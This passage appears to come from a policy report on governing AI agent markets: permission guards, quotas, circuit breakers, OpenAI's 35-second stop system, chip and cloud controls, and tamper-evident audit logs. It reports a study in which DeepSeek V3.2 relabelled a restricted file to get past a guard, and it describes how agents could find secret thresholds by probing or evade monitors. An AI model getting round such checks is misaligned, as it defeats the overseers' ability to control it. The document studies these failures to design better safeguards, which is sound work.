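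The value of the in-house route ranged from 2 to 10, while the route through Beta was always worth 10, or 9 with approval. An agent therefore had little to gain by breaking the rule instead of asking for approval. The study tested four models, with 384 runs under each set of rules.

| Rules | Broke the restriction | Finished within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short instruction | 7.0% | 90.9% |
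| Detailed instruction | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed instruction and the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0% | 95.6% |

A guard here is software that can refuse an action. The guard that checked labels failed 22 times, always in runs where an ordinary change to the file could switch the file's label to "allowed". In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, relabelled the file and then sent it to Beta. Nobody had told it to look for a loophole. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 failures, and two of the other models had none.

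The study created this loophole on purpose, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often real systems would fail. But the study does show that some models will use such a loophole without encouragement. A guard should therefore rely on a record the agent can't change.

The detailed instruction and the guard that checked the original restriction were the two methods that prevented every violation. Agents given the detailed instruction never tried to break the restriction, while those under the guard tried in 51 runs and the guard stopped them each time. The agents then finished the task properly in 44 of those runs, because the guard refused only the forbidden action and let them try something else. A marketplace that can't write other firms' prompts would need the guard, while a firm that owns its agents could use both.

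The comparison doesn't show that instructions generally work better than software. The detailed instruction warned agents that relabelling a file doesn't lift its restriction, but the agents facing the label guard got no such warning. Only the planning agent was a language model, and the simulation completed the specialists' work automatically. Zero violations in 384 runs is also compatible with a true violation rate of almost 1 percent.

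### Quotas on shared resources

Permissions don't prevent agents from exhausting a resource they are all allowed to use. GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and co-authors, was an early demonstration in which language-model agents shared renewable resources such as fisheries and pastures. Reid and colleagues report that, with neutral instructions, the agents usually exhausted the resource quickly even though a sustainable strategy was available.

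Even a little overuse can exhaust a shared resource. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that maximum. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, 40 tonnes remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month's catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents take all of them.

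A quota of 10 tonnes each prevents this, but only while the lake is full. If disease reduces the stock to 60 tonnes, the same quota removes 50. The remaining 10 grow to only 20, and the agents take them all the following month. Keeping the stock at 60 tonnes would require a quota of 6 tonnes each. An overseer therefore needs to measure the stock and adjust the quota when the stock changes.

In a more recent test, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents decide in each round whether to request one unit of a resource that could supply one or two. The agents couldn't communicate but could see how many had made requests in recent rounds. Larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 percent. Random choices, with the odds matched to the supply, would have overloaded it in about 26 percent of rounds with three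 agents sharing one unit and 31 percent with four sharing two.

Mori and Johnson suggest that agents reasoning in similar ways from the same history tend to act together. The payoffs may also explain part of the result. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was enough supply or for waiting when the others caused an overload. When three agents share one unit and all request it with the same probability, requesting and waiting earn the same points on average only if that probability is one half. At that probability, the supply is overloaded half the time. The smaller models' result is therefore close to what these payoffs encourage. The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain, because Mori and Johnson didn't keep all other conditions the same.

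An overseer who controls access to the supply can prevent overload entirely by having agents take turns or by holding a lottery each round, so the agents don't have to solve this problem themselves. When several firms share the supply, the limit has to apply to all of them, like the cap on the shared data service.

### Whether to tell agents the cap

A separate experiment in Abdullah X's study gave four agents a shared supply of 100 units of computing power. Each agent could see what all four tasks needed and made one request. Software cut any request above 30 units to 30. If the requests still totaled more than 100, each agent received the same fraction of its request.

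Some agents knew about the 30-unit cap and others did not. Among agents that needed less than 30 units and were told to serve only their own principal, none of 256 requested exactly 30 when the cap was hidden and 7 did when it was visible, an increase of 2.73 percentage points. Among agents told to maximise the benefit to everyone, the number rose from 2 to 16 of 256, or by 5.47 points. Both figures fell to zero when a brief note described 30 as an upper limit and asked agents to claim no more than they needed.

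The effect is small, but these requests can hurt other agents. Suppose four agents need 28, 28, 24 and 20 units from a supply of 100, which is divided in proportion to their requests. If the last agent requests 30 instead of 20, the requests total 110. It receives about 27 units, 7 more than it needs, while the two agents that need 28 get only about 25 each. Explaining what a cap is for takes almost no effort and may prevent this.

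The cap also shows the problem with separate contracts, since all four agents could stay within it and still request 120 units in total. A cap of 25 would keep the total from exceeding 100, but an agent that needed only 10 would leave 15 units idle even if another needed 40.

Congestion pricing, which charges more when demand is high, can reduce this waste. GPT-4.1 Mini agents requested far too much when told to maximise the benefit to everyone, because some asked for enough to cover the whole group's needs. Without a cap, the group achieved 83 percent efficiency. A visible cap raised this to 90 percent, a hidden cap to 96 percent and congestion pricing to 97 percent. These figures come from an unplanned analysis of one model in single-round experiments, so they are weak evidence for choosing between a hidden cap and congestion pricing.

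### Spending limits that travel with a payment

A spending limit is most reliable when the party moving the money checks it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, does this with digitally signed statements called mandates. A principal might sign a mandate allowing an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 before Friday. Only someone with the principal's secret key can produce the signature, but others can verify it. The agent presents the mandate when it buys, and the seller or payment company can check the price and date. If the agent or an attacker changes $120 to $1,200, the signature no longer matches.

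A planted instruction might still lead the agent to buy the wrong shoes, but it couldn't make the agent spend more than $120 under that mandate. The payment company also has to prevent reuse, because an agent that could show the same mandate to ten sellers could spend $1,200. The company can do this by accepting each mandate only once or by keeping a running total of the spending under it.

A signature proves that the principal once approved the limit, but the principal may have changed it since. The purchasing agent in Reid and colleagues' example could still hold a valid signature for $20,000 after its principal lowered the limit. Short expiry dates reduce this risk. For large purchases, the payment company can also check whether the principal has cancelled the approval before it transfers the money.

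### Slowing activity before stopping it

Quotas limit each agent, but many small actions can still add up to a crisis, so a circuit breaker responds to the agents' combined activity. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The system would first raise charges or impose speed limits on particular agents or parts of the market. In the most serious cases, it would pause all non-essential activity.

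Consider the insurance market described earlier, in which shopping agents all rush to the cheapest seller. Suppose it has 10,000 shopping agents, which normally make up to 20 requests a minute to switch seller. A tiered circuit breaker could work as follows:

1. **Indicator.** The marketplace counts requests to switch each minute. It counts requests rather than completed switches so that it can act before prices respond.
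2. **Threshold.** It sets a lower threshold of 100 requests a minute and an upper one of 400.
3. **Slowing.** Above 100, each request waits for a random time of up to an hour. This spreads out the surge and lets agents cancel if prices change.
4. **Halt.** Above 400, all switching stops, but existing policies stay in force and customers can still make claims.
5. **Review.** A person finds out whether the cause was a pricing mistake, an attack or a genuine change in the market.
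6. **Restart.** The marketplace asks agents whether they still want to switch and releases the requests gradually. If 3,000 are waiting, releasing 50 a minute takes an hour. Releasing them all at once could set off another surge.

If requests double every minute from 20, they pass 100 after a little over two minutes and 400 two minutes later. A committee couldn't meet in that time, so the slowing and the halt have to be automatic.

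Having two thresholds also makes false alarms less disruptive. If normal activity passes 100 in one minute out of every 10,000, the marketplace slows switching unnecessarily about once a week. A weekly delay may be acceptable, but a weekly halt probably would not be. An attacker could also trigger a halt, for example by registering thousands of agents to freeze a rival's sales. Slowing only the accounts behind a surge reduces the attacker's effect on everyone else.

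### What stock markets show

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts don't apply near the end of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day.

Reid and colleagues note that the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. The market-wide breaker never triggered because it then required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell about 9 percent at its lowest point. Some individual shares, however, had lost nearly all their value. A smaller breaker at a Chicago exchange did trigger, pausing trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. The pause may not have been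 the only cause, but the episode suggests that an overseer should monitor parts of a market as well as the average, and that even a very short stop may help when computers do the trading.

A breaker can also encourage the rush it is meant to prevent. Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, and their sales bring the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China introduced a breaker in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5 percent within about a quarter of an hour. After the pause, the fall reached 7 percent in about two minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker after that day's trading.

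The speed of the second fall fits the magnet effect, but bad news could also have caused it. AI agents might react similarly, since the simulated depositors in the study by Fu and colleagues often brought down a bank when they had made no agreement to stay. In the insurance market, slowing requests before halting them may weaken the effect because agents lose access in stages. An overseer can test this by running the same simulated surge with and without an upper threshold and comparing how fast requests rise just below that level.

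### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks jobs across the company's research computers, including training, testing and data processing. The system can automatically halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training and, depending on the risk, raises an alert or pauses the job directly. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions briefly instead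 of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

Thirty-five seconds may be slow for software. Harmful activity that doubles every minute grows by half in that time, so an overseer who wants to keep it below 400 actions a minute would have to order the stop at about 267. Refusing further output may also not be enough, since a program the model has already started could keep running.

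Detecting a problem can take much longer than stopping it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff couldn't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, they had to pause the activity. Under those rules, a job might run for an hour before anyone ordered a stop, although the monitor can pause the most worrying jobs without waiting. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

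Some automatic stops need less judgement because normal activity should never trigger them. OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), states that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to set a threshold for how much access is acceptable.

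If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. This design, called failing closed, prevents an agent from escaping control by disabling the system. In a research laboratory, the main drawback is lost time. In a hospital or a payment network, refusing every request could do serious harm, so the overseer would need to decide in advance which activities can continue. A marketplace can't copy the whole design because other firms run the models. It can refuse those firms' transactions but can't block their models' output.

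### Secret or published thresholds

Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers for automatic stops hidden so that agents can't stay just below them, for example by spacing out a burst of transactions. They compare this to financial audits, in which companies don't know exactly what the auditor will check. They would also withhold details of the monitoring system from all agents. Reid and colleagues likewise recommend hiding the levels at which a breaker on a shared resource responds.

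Publishing the thresholds lets honest firms challenge any that are too strict and design their agents to stay within the rules. Secrecy makes it easier for an operator to hide mistakes or favour its own agents, as the cheating host did in the simulated town. Secrecy also helps established firms, which may have learned from experience roughly where the limits are.

The experiments above offer only limited support for keeping limits and checks secret from agents. Revealing the cap on computing power led a few agents to request more than they needed, but it didn't help them evade the cap. The guard that checked labels is more relevant, because some agents used their knowledge of what it checked to get around it. But the study didn't test a version that kept the method secret, and checking the original restriction solved the problem without secrecy.

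Agents can also discover a secret threshold by testing it. If testing is safe, an agent can find a threshold between 1 and 1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. The overseer can slow this down by penalising each breach or by changing the threshold often. If the threshold is set randomly between 80 and 120 each day, an agent that accepts only a 5 percent chance of triggering it has to stay at or below 82. The uncertainty makes agents keep a wider margin, but it also makes honest agents give up some useful activity.

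The case for keeping a threshold secret depends on whether the overseer minds agents operating just below it. An agent that uses 29 units of a 30-unit quota is complying, so hiding the quota achieves little and makes planning harder. The same is true of permissions and spending limits. A collusion detector's threshold, however, is only a rough sign of misconduct. Sellers that collude just below it still harm shoppers, so the overseer has good reason to keep the exact level secret.

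Circuit breakers for sudden surges fall between these cases. Firms need to know that trading may stop and what will happen to unfinished transactions, but publishing an exact threshold may encourage a rush to trade as activity approaches it. An overseer could publish the indicators, the possible responses and the rules for restarting, but keep the exact thresholds secret. It could give the thresholds to an independent auditor in advance, so that it can't change them later to justify a halt. After each halt, it could tell affected firms which indicator triggered the halt and let them appeal.

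## Limits built into chips and computing services

OpenAI can stop its models within 35 seconds because it controls the computers that run them. Most overseers lack such control, and a firm can remove software limits from a computer it administers. But every agent needs computing power, and only a few companies supply it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power and that Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest. Cloud companies are another point of control. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, they own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. An overseer able to set rules for chip and cloud companies could therefore affect agents without dealing directly with their owners.

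### How the controls work

Attestation lets a chip prove what software it is running. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip where the owner can't read it. When the chip starts, it computes a short fingerprint of its software. A verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together, so the owner can't replay an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Nvidia's data-centre chips already support attestation, but the fingerprint normally covers the chip's own low-level software and settings, not the model or the agents' instructions.

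A location check times how long a chip takes to answer a server. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip appear farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it appear closer. The chip must also sign the reply with its secret key, or another machine near the server could answer instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports these checks, puts their accuracy at about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That accuracy requires a server fairly close to the chip.

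Metering records how much work a chip does, so an overseer can compare that with what the owner declared. A time-limited licence is a signed permission with an expiry date, and the chip slows down or stops if the licence isn't renewed. The overseer can therefore disable a smuggled chip without finding it, by letting its licence run out. The two controls can also be combined, for instance in a licence that covers a million hours of chip time, with the meter showing when the owner has used them.

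Limits on the links between chips restrict how many can work together. Large models run best when many chips exchange data quickly, and Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 system joins 72 of them in one rack. A chip could block fast connections to any chip outside an approved group, though its owner could still run small models on single chips. The United States used a cruder version of this limit in its 2022 export rules, which took link speed into account. Nvidia responded by making chips for China with slower links, a limit that nobody could adjust after the sale.

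Checks on cloud customers need no special hardware. The provider verifies who is renting the computers, watches for unusual use and can close the account. A customer can get around the checks by spreading its work across several providers or renting through a reseller. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The reporting duty would not have covered a customer that ran a million agents without training any models.

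| Mechanism | Possible use for an overseer of agents | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Admit only agents whose models run on approved systems | Exists for a chip's basic software; proposed for whole workloads |
| Location checks | Find chips that have left their approved country | Early, optional use |
| Metering | Compare actual use with declared use | Owners monitor their own chips; tamper-resistant reports to outsiders are only proposed |
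| Time-limited licences | Let an operator's permission lapse after a breach | Only proposed |
| Limits on links | Prevent unapproved large clusters | Fixed limits have existed; adjustable ones are only proposed |
| Cloud customer checks | Refuse or cut off an operator | Identity and payment checks exist; checks on how customers use agents are not standard |

### A second processor to enforce the rules

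*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these controls in one design. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" would monitor each AI chip and check its use against agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering, for example by erasing its keys if someone opened the enclosure.

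The designers call the system flexible because authorised parties could update its rules after the sale. Suppose a rule allows a chip to run only models that have passed a safety test, and only up to a set amount of work each month. The guarantee processor would look for a signed test certificate that matched the model, then check the meter against the monthly limit. If either check failed, it would block the work. An outside verifier would learn only whether the chip had followed the rule, so the firm could keep its model and data private.

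*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses building these limits through changes to a chip's low-level software, additions to existing hardware or new chip designs. In its "interlock" design, a guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes to and from the AI chip, so it can withhold the data. The chips could also form encrypted clusters, in which only members can read the traffic.

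A software change would be quicker to introduce than a new chip but easier for an owner to defeat. Even the strongest version depends on recognising what a chip is doing. Proving that billions of operations belong to one approved model is much harder than counting them, which is fairly simple. The design is still a proposal, so overseers can't use it to set limits now.

### Nvidia's location software and the Chip Security Act

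Of the new controls, location checks are the closest to wide use. Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of the AI chips in its data centres. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) describes a trial of Nvidia software that uses signal delays to estimate which country or region a chip is in. Nvidia planned to offer the software first for its Blackwell chips and was considering older ones. Wccftech later described an initial rollout in which customers choose whether to install it. Nvidia told the site that the software contains no kill switch.

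Optional software helps an owner who has lost track of a chip, but a smuggler can leave it off. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of check on advanced chips sent abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the law takes effect to require a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose location signals or settle for inspections or other methods.

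Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. Location signals would be harder to prepare for if the server sent them at unpredictable times.

The practicality of the signals is disputed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Its own software is better evidence that the method works,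 at least for identifying which country a chip is in when the owner cooperates.

By mid-November 2026, the bill had not become law. It was one of three chip-security bills that lawmakers might add to the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. Even if it passes, it will let an overseer locate chips but not see what they are running.

### From a compute ceiling to a number of agents

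Suppose an overseer limits a firm to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. In a benchmark of coding agents, Nvidia reports that each GB300 can serve 57.5 agents at once, so the firm could run 57,500 such agents.

This assumes that every agent uses DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and that the firm uses none of the chips for training. It also assumes that each agent receives at least 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second in three quarters of its requests. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

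| Assumption | Agents running on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|
| GB300 chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agents always active | 57,500 |
| The same, but with older H200 chips | 1,400 |
| GB300 chips with the most capable models | roughly 1,000 to 5,000 |
| GB300 chips, DeepSeek V4 Pro, each agent active a tenth of the time | up to 575,000, about 57,500 of them active at once |

The measured gap between the two chips is probably somewhat too large. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, explains that Nvidia itself tuned the GB300 system. Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have more room for improvement.

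The range for the most capable models is based on a forecast in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026). Li and Bye estimate that the chips manufacturers could produce by the end of 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. With top models, the same chips would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works about 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, so this is equivalent to about 33 million to 167 million agents. Multiplying 57,500 by the ratio of these figures to 1.9 billion gives the range in the table.

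The length of the text that agents work with matters as much as the model. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 GB200 chips can produce 400,000 tokens a second with a different model, Kimi K2.6, and prompts of 8,000 tokens. At 35 tokens a second for each agent, that is about 159 agents per chip. Across all the chips in the estimate, output falls by 70 percent with prompts of 25,000 tokens and to a fortieth with prompts of 128,000. If the GB200 follows the same pattern, each chip can serve 48 agents at 25,000 tokens and 4 at 128,000. Nvidia's figure of 57.5, for prompts averaging about 27,000 tokens, is close to the 48.

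A compute ceiling is a crude way to control agents in a single marketplace. All 10,000 shopping agents in the insurance market could run continuously on 174 GB300 chips, which fill less than three racks. A ceiling low enough to prevent their stampede would also stop the firm from doing almost anything else. Ceilings make more sense for very large populations, such as tens of millions of agents started by one operator.

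A fixed ceiling also allows more agents as technology improves. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold while its raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.77 times as many agents as a year earlier. Under a ceiling set in operations per second, a firm that kept up with the average improvement could go from running 57,500 agents to about 102,000 after one year and 180,000 after two. To hold the number steady, the overseer would have to cut the ceiling by 43 percent a year.

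A ceiling set specifically at 1,000 GB300 chips would loosen more slowly, since only better software and models could raise the number of agents those chips can run. The overseer could also limit tokens. At 30 tokens a second each, 57,500 agents produce about 1.7 million tokens a second, however efficient the chips are. But a basic hardware meter counts operations, so a token limit would depend on the software that reports the tokens.

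### What a chip can't reveal about agents

None of these calculations gives the actual number of agents on a chip. The chip processes requests in batches, and 1,000 requests might come from 1,000 agents or from one agent exploring many options. A batch may also mix work from several firms with ordinary chatbot conversations. The software that forwards the requests may record who sent them, but the chip can process them without that information.

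Collusion is even harder to detect at this level. Two sales agents that keep prices high do much the same kinds of calculation as two that compete. A record of every operation would show that both chips were busy, but the evidence of collusion would be in the prices. An agent also does much of its work elsewhere, on the ordinary processors that run its web browser or on a payment company's servers.

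A cloud company's records can show who pays for the computing. But if that customer sells an agent service to thousands of businesses, the cloud company may not know which business gave a particular agent its task. In that case, it can cut off the whole service, which also stops the honest businesses' agents, but it can't cut off only the business responsible.

### Objections and replies

Any new control will arrive after owners have installed a huge number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip. Proponents can reply that new chips will soon provide most of the computing power. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that continued, chips sold before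 a rule took effect would provide 40 percent of total computing power after one year and 16 percent after two. Their share of the capacity to run agents would be even smaller, because each older chip serves fewer agents. A software update could also add location checks to some old chips.

Owners worry about privacy and hidden access. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors for the United States, which Nvidia denies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the location software would be transparent, under the owner's control and limited to channels that data centres already use. This answers the worry well for a check that reveals only a rough location. Metering is more intrusive because it could show a competitor or a foreign government how busy a firm is, unless the chip reports only whether the firm stayed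 within its limit.

Whoever issues licences could also use them to shut down a rival company or another country's hospitals. Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to a clause in an earlier version of the bill saying that it could not be read as requiring a kill switch. But a time-limited licence is a kind of kill switch, so defending location checks this way means giving up the control that would do most to stop a dangerous group of agents. Petrie and colleagues instead propose publishing the whole design so that all sides can inspect it. An overseer could also require several independent parties to sign each change to the rules, much as the organisations in the simulated town had to accept one another's actions.

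Security flaws could undermine all the controls that rely on secret keys. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which a smuggler or a dishonest owner has. A secure enclosure is meant to make such an attack harder, and the attacker may have to repeat the attack on every machine. But if one stolen key lets many chips pass as genuine, the attacker only has to break into one enclosure. Surprise inspections would provide a check that doesn't depend on the keys.

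Buyers may also turn to suppliers whose chips have no such limits, such as Huawei, or to smugglers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Proponents can reply that the alternatives are still small. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to China and 72 percent to the United States. Because the Chip Security Act covers chips sent abroad, the large U.S. share also means that most of the computing power that runs agents would fall outside it. To limit agents on chips in the United States, an overseer would need domestic rules or the cooperation of the cloud companies that own the chips.

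## Requiring agent identities and auditable logs

A cloud company's records can show who paid for an agent's computing, but not which decision went wrong. Suppose a supermarket's purchasing agent asks a forecasting company's agent how much ice cream the supermarket will sell next week. The forecasting agent replies "1,200", meaning tubs. The purchasing agent orders "1,200" from a wholesaler, whose agent reads this as cases of 24 and sends 28,800 tubs. Most of the ice cream melts because the supermarket's freezers can't hold it.

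All three firms kept records, but they don't establish who should pay. The forecasting company saved its agent's answer but not the question, so nobody knows whether the question specified a unit. The supermarket saved the order but not the forecast behind it. The wholesaler recorded that the order came from "purchasing-agent 2.1", a name that hundreds of agents share. It didn't record why its own agent assumed the quantity was in cases. Each firm can argue that its agent acted reasonably on the message it received.

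Tomašev and colleagues call this difficulty the "problem of many hands". Better logs would help the firms correct the right agent and help an overseer penalise the right principal, though they wouldn't have prevented the original mistake.

### What to record

A useful entry for the supermarket's order would contain at least the following.

| Field | Content for the ice cream order | Question it helps answer |
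|---|---|---|
| Agent | An identifier that no other agent shares | Which of the many similar agents placed the order? |
| Principal | The company that answers for the agent | Who pays if the agent was at fault? |
| Authority | Permission to spend up to $5,000, and the result of the check | Did the order exceed the limit? |
| Message | The exact text the agent received and sent | Did anyone mention tubs or cases? |
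| Tool call | The data the agent entered in the wholesaler's system, and the reply | Did the agent leave the unit blank? |
| Time | When each step happened | Did a correction arrive before the order? |
| Preceding step | The identifier of the forecast that the agent relied on | Where did "1,200" come from? |

Nwodo and Garg (2026), in *Governance as Infrastructure*, propose a similar minimum. They want the log to name every party in the chain of authority, such as the employee who asked for the order, the agent that acted for the employee and the software the agent used. If the log names only one "actor", an investigator can't tell whether the employee approved the order or the agent went beyond its instructions. They also recommend that the software controlling access log its refusals. A refused request never reaches the tool, so the tool's own log won't contain it.

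Audit logs have no settled standard format yet. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Its required fields cover most of the table, but there is no separate field for the principal. They also record whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. An entry written afterwards may be accurate, but it can't show that anyone checked the agent's authority before it acted. The draft therefore requires software to log a refusal before the action would have taken place.

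The draft is better suited to logging within a single firm than to settling a dispute between companies, like the ice cream one. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace bad outcomes through several principals' agents, points out that the draft assumes the log has one writer and doesn't include receipts for messages. The supermarket could keep a perfect log in this format and still be unable to prove what the forecasting company received.

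### Binding an agent to a legal person

A name and version number narrow down which agent acted but don't identify it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes partial identifiers, because all agents started from the same release share them. Those agents also share a fingerprint of the model's weights. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes a separate identifier for each instance, meaning each running copy. A user account can't tell agents apart if one customer runs 50 of them through it.

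Even a unique identifier may not reveal who is responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term identity binding for linking an agent, or its actions, to an existing legal identity such as a person or company. In the ice cream example, it could work as follows:

1. The supermarket proves to a registrar that it is a registered company.
2. Its agent receives a private key, which it uses to sign messages, and a public key, which others use to check the signatures.
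3. The registrar signs a certificate that links the public key to the supermarket and has an expiry date.
4. The agent signs its order and attaches the certificate. The wholesaler checks both signatures and asks whether the registrar has cancelled the certificate.

The wholesaler doesn't need to learn the supermarket's name. Under the design in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the registrar keeps the identity of the legal person behind an agent, and other parties can verify only that this person has been identified. A court could order the registrar to disclose the name after a dispute. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests that attaching a user's identity directly may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent interacts with critical infrastructure.

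An agent can also generate its own keys without a registrar. Others can then recognise it when it returns, and no central body can refuse it an identity. But its owner can create a thousand more identities at almost no cost, which is how fake reviewers overwhelmed the blockchain rating system described earlier. Sharif's draft would put such an agent on the second-lowest of five trust levels, below agents whose identity an outside authority has signed.

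Binding has limits too. A thief who copies the private key can sign orders in the supermarket's name until the registrar cancels the certificate. A fraudster can register a company with no assets, so the overseer may still need to require a deposit.

*How to Count AIs* calls an agent's link to a human principal "thin" identity and the identification of the agent itself "thick" identity. Thin identity is enough to bill the supermarket, but thick identity matters if the overseer wants to suspend the agent or give it a reputation. Thick identity is harder to establish because the owner can replace the agent's model, edit its memory or run ten copies of it. A practical rule would be to require a new certificate after a major change and to note which certificate it replaced, so that the new version keeps the old one's record.

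### Making changes detectable

A firm that faces a large bill has a reason to edit its log. Logging software can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing even one character produces a different hash, and finding other data with the same hash is impractical.

Suppose the wholesaler's log has three entries, for receiving the order, choosing the unit and shipping the goods. The software computes the hash of the first entry, say 7a3, and includes it in the second. It then hashes the second entry, including the 7a3, and puts the result in the third. If the wholesaler later changes "1,200" in the first entry to "1,200 cases", the hash of that entry becomes, say, c09, which doesn't match the 7a3 in the second entry. An auditor can then see that someone changed the log. Real hashes are much longer. Those in Sharif's format have 64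 characters.

The wholesaler could avoid detection by recomputing every later hash as well. To prevent this, it has to regularly send its latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as the other firms or a timestamping service. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that logs kept within the operator's own systems still require others to trust the operator. If the wholesaler sends a hash every hour, it can rewrite at most the last hour's entries without detection.

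When several firms take part, each signs its own part of the record, so the wholesaler can't invent entries in the supermarket's name. The recipient of a message should also sign a receipt containing the message's hash. If the forecasting company had sent "1,200 tubs" and held a receipt for it, the supermarket couldn't later claim to have received only "1,200".

A dishonest operator might show one version of its log to a customer and another to a regulator. Each version could pass the checks on its own. The customer and regulator can detect the difference by comparing the latest hashes they hold.

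Checking one old entry in a long chain can mean recomputing all the hashes that follow it. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The software hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that the log contains a particular entry, the operator supplies that entry and the neighbouring hash from each round, but doesn't have to show any other entry. The auditor uses these to recompute the root and compares it with the one the operator sent out earlier. Each round halves the number of hashes, so for a log of 1,048,576 entries the proof needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

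The method is well established outside AI. *Right to History* (2026) notes that public logs of website security certificates use it to protect billions of certificates. It also cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

### What an intact log can't prove

Cryptography can show that nobody has changed an entry since the operator sent out its hash, but not that the entry was true. If the purchasing agent wrote "manager approved" when no manager had, the chain would preserve the false statement. The manager's signature would be better evidence, because the agent couldn't produce it without the manager's key.

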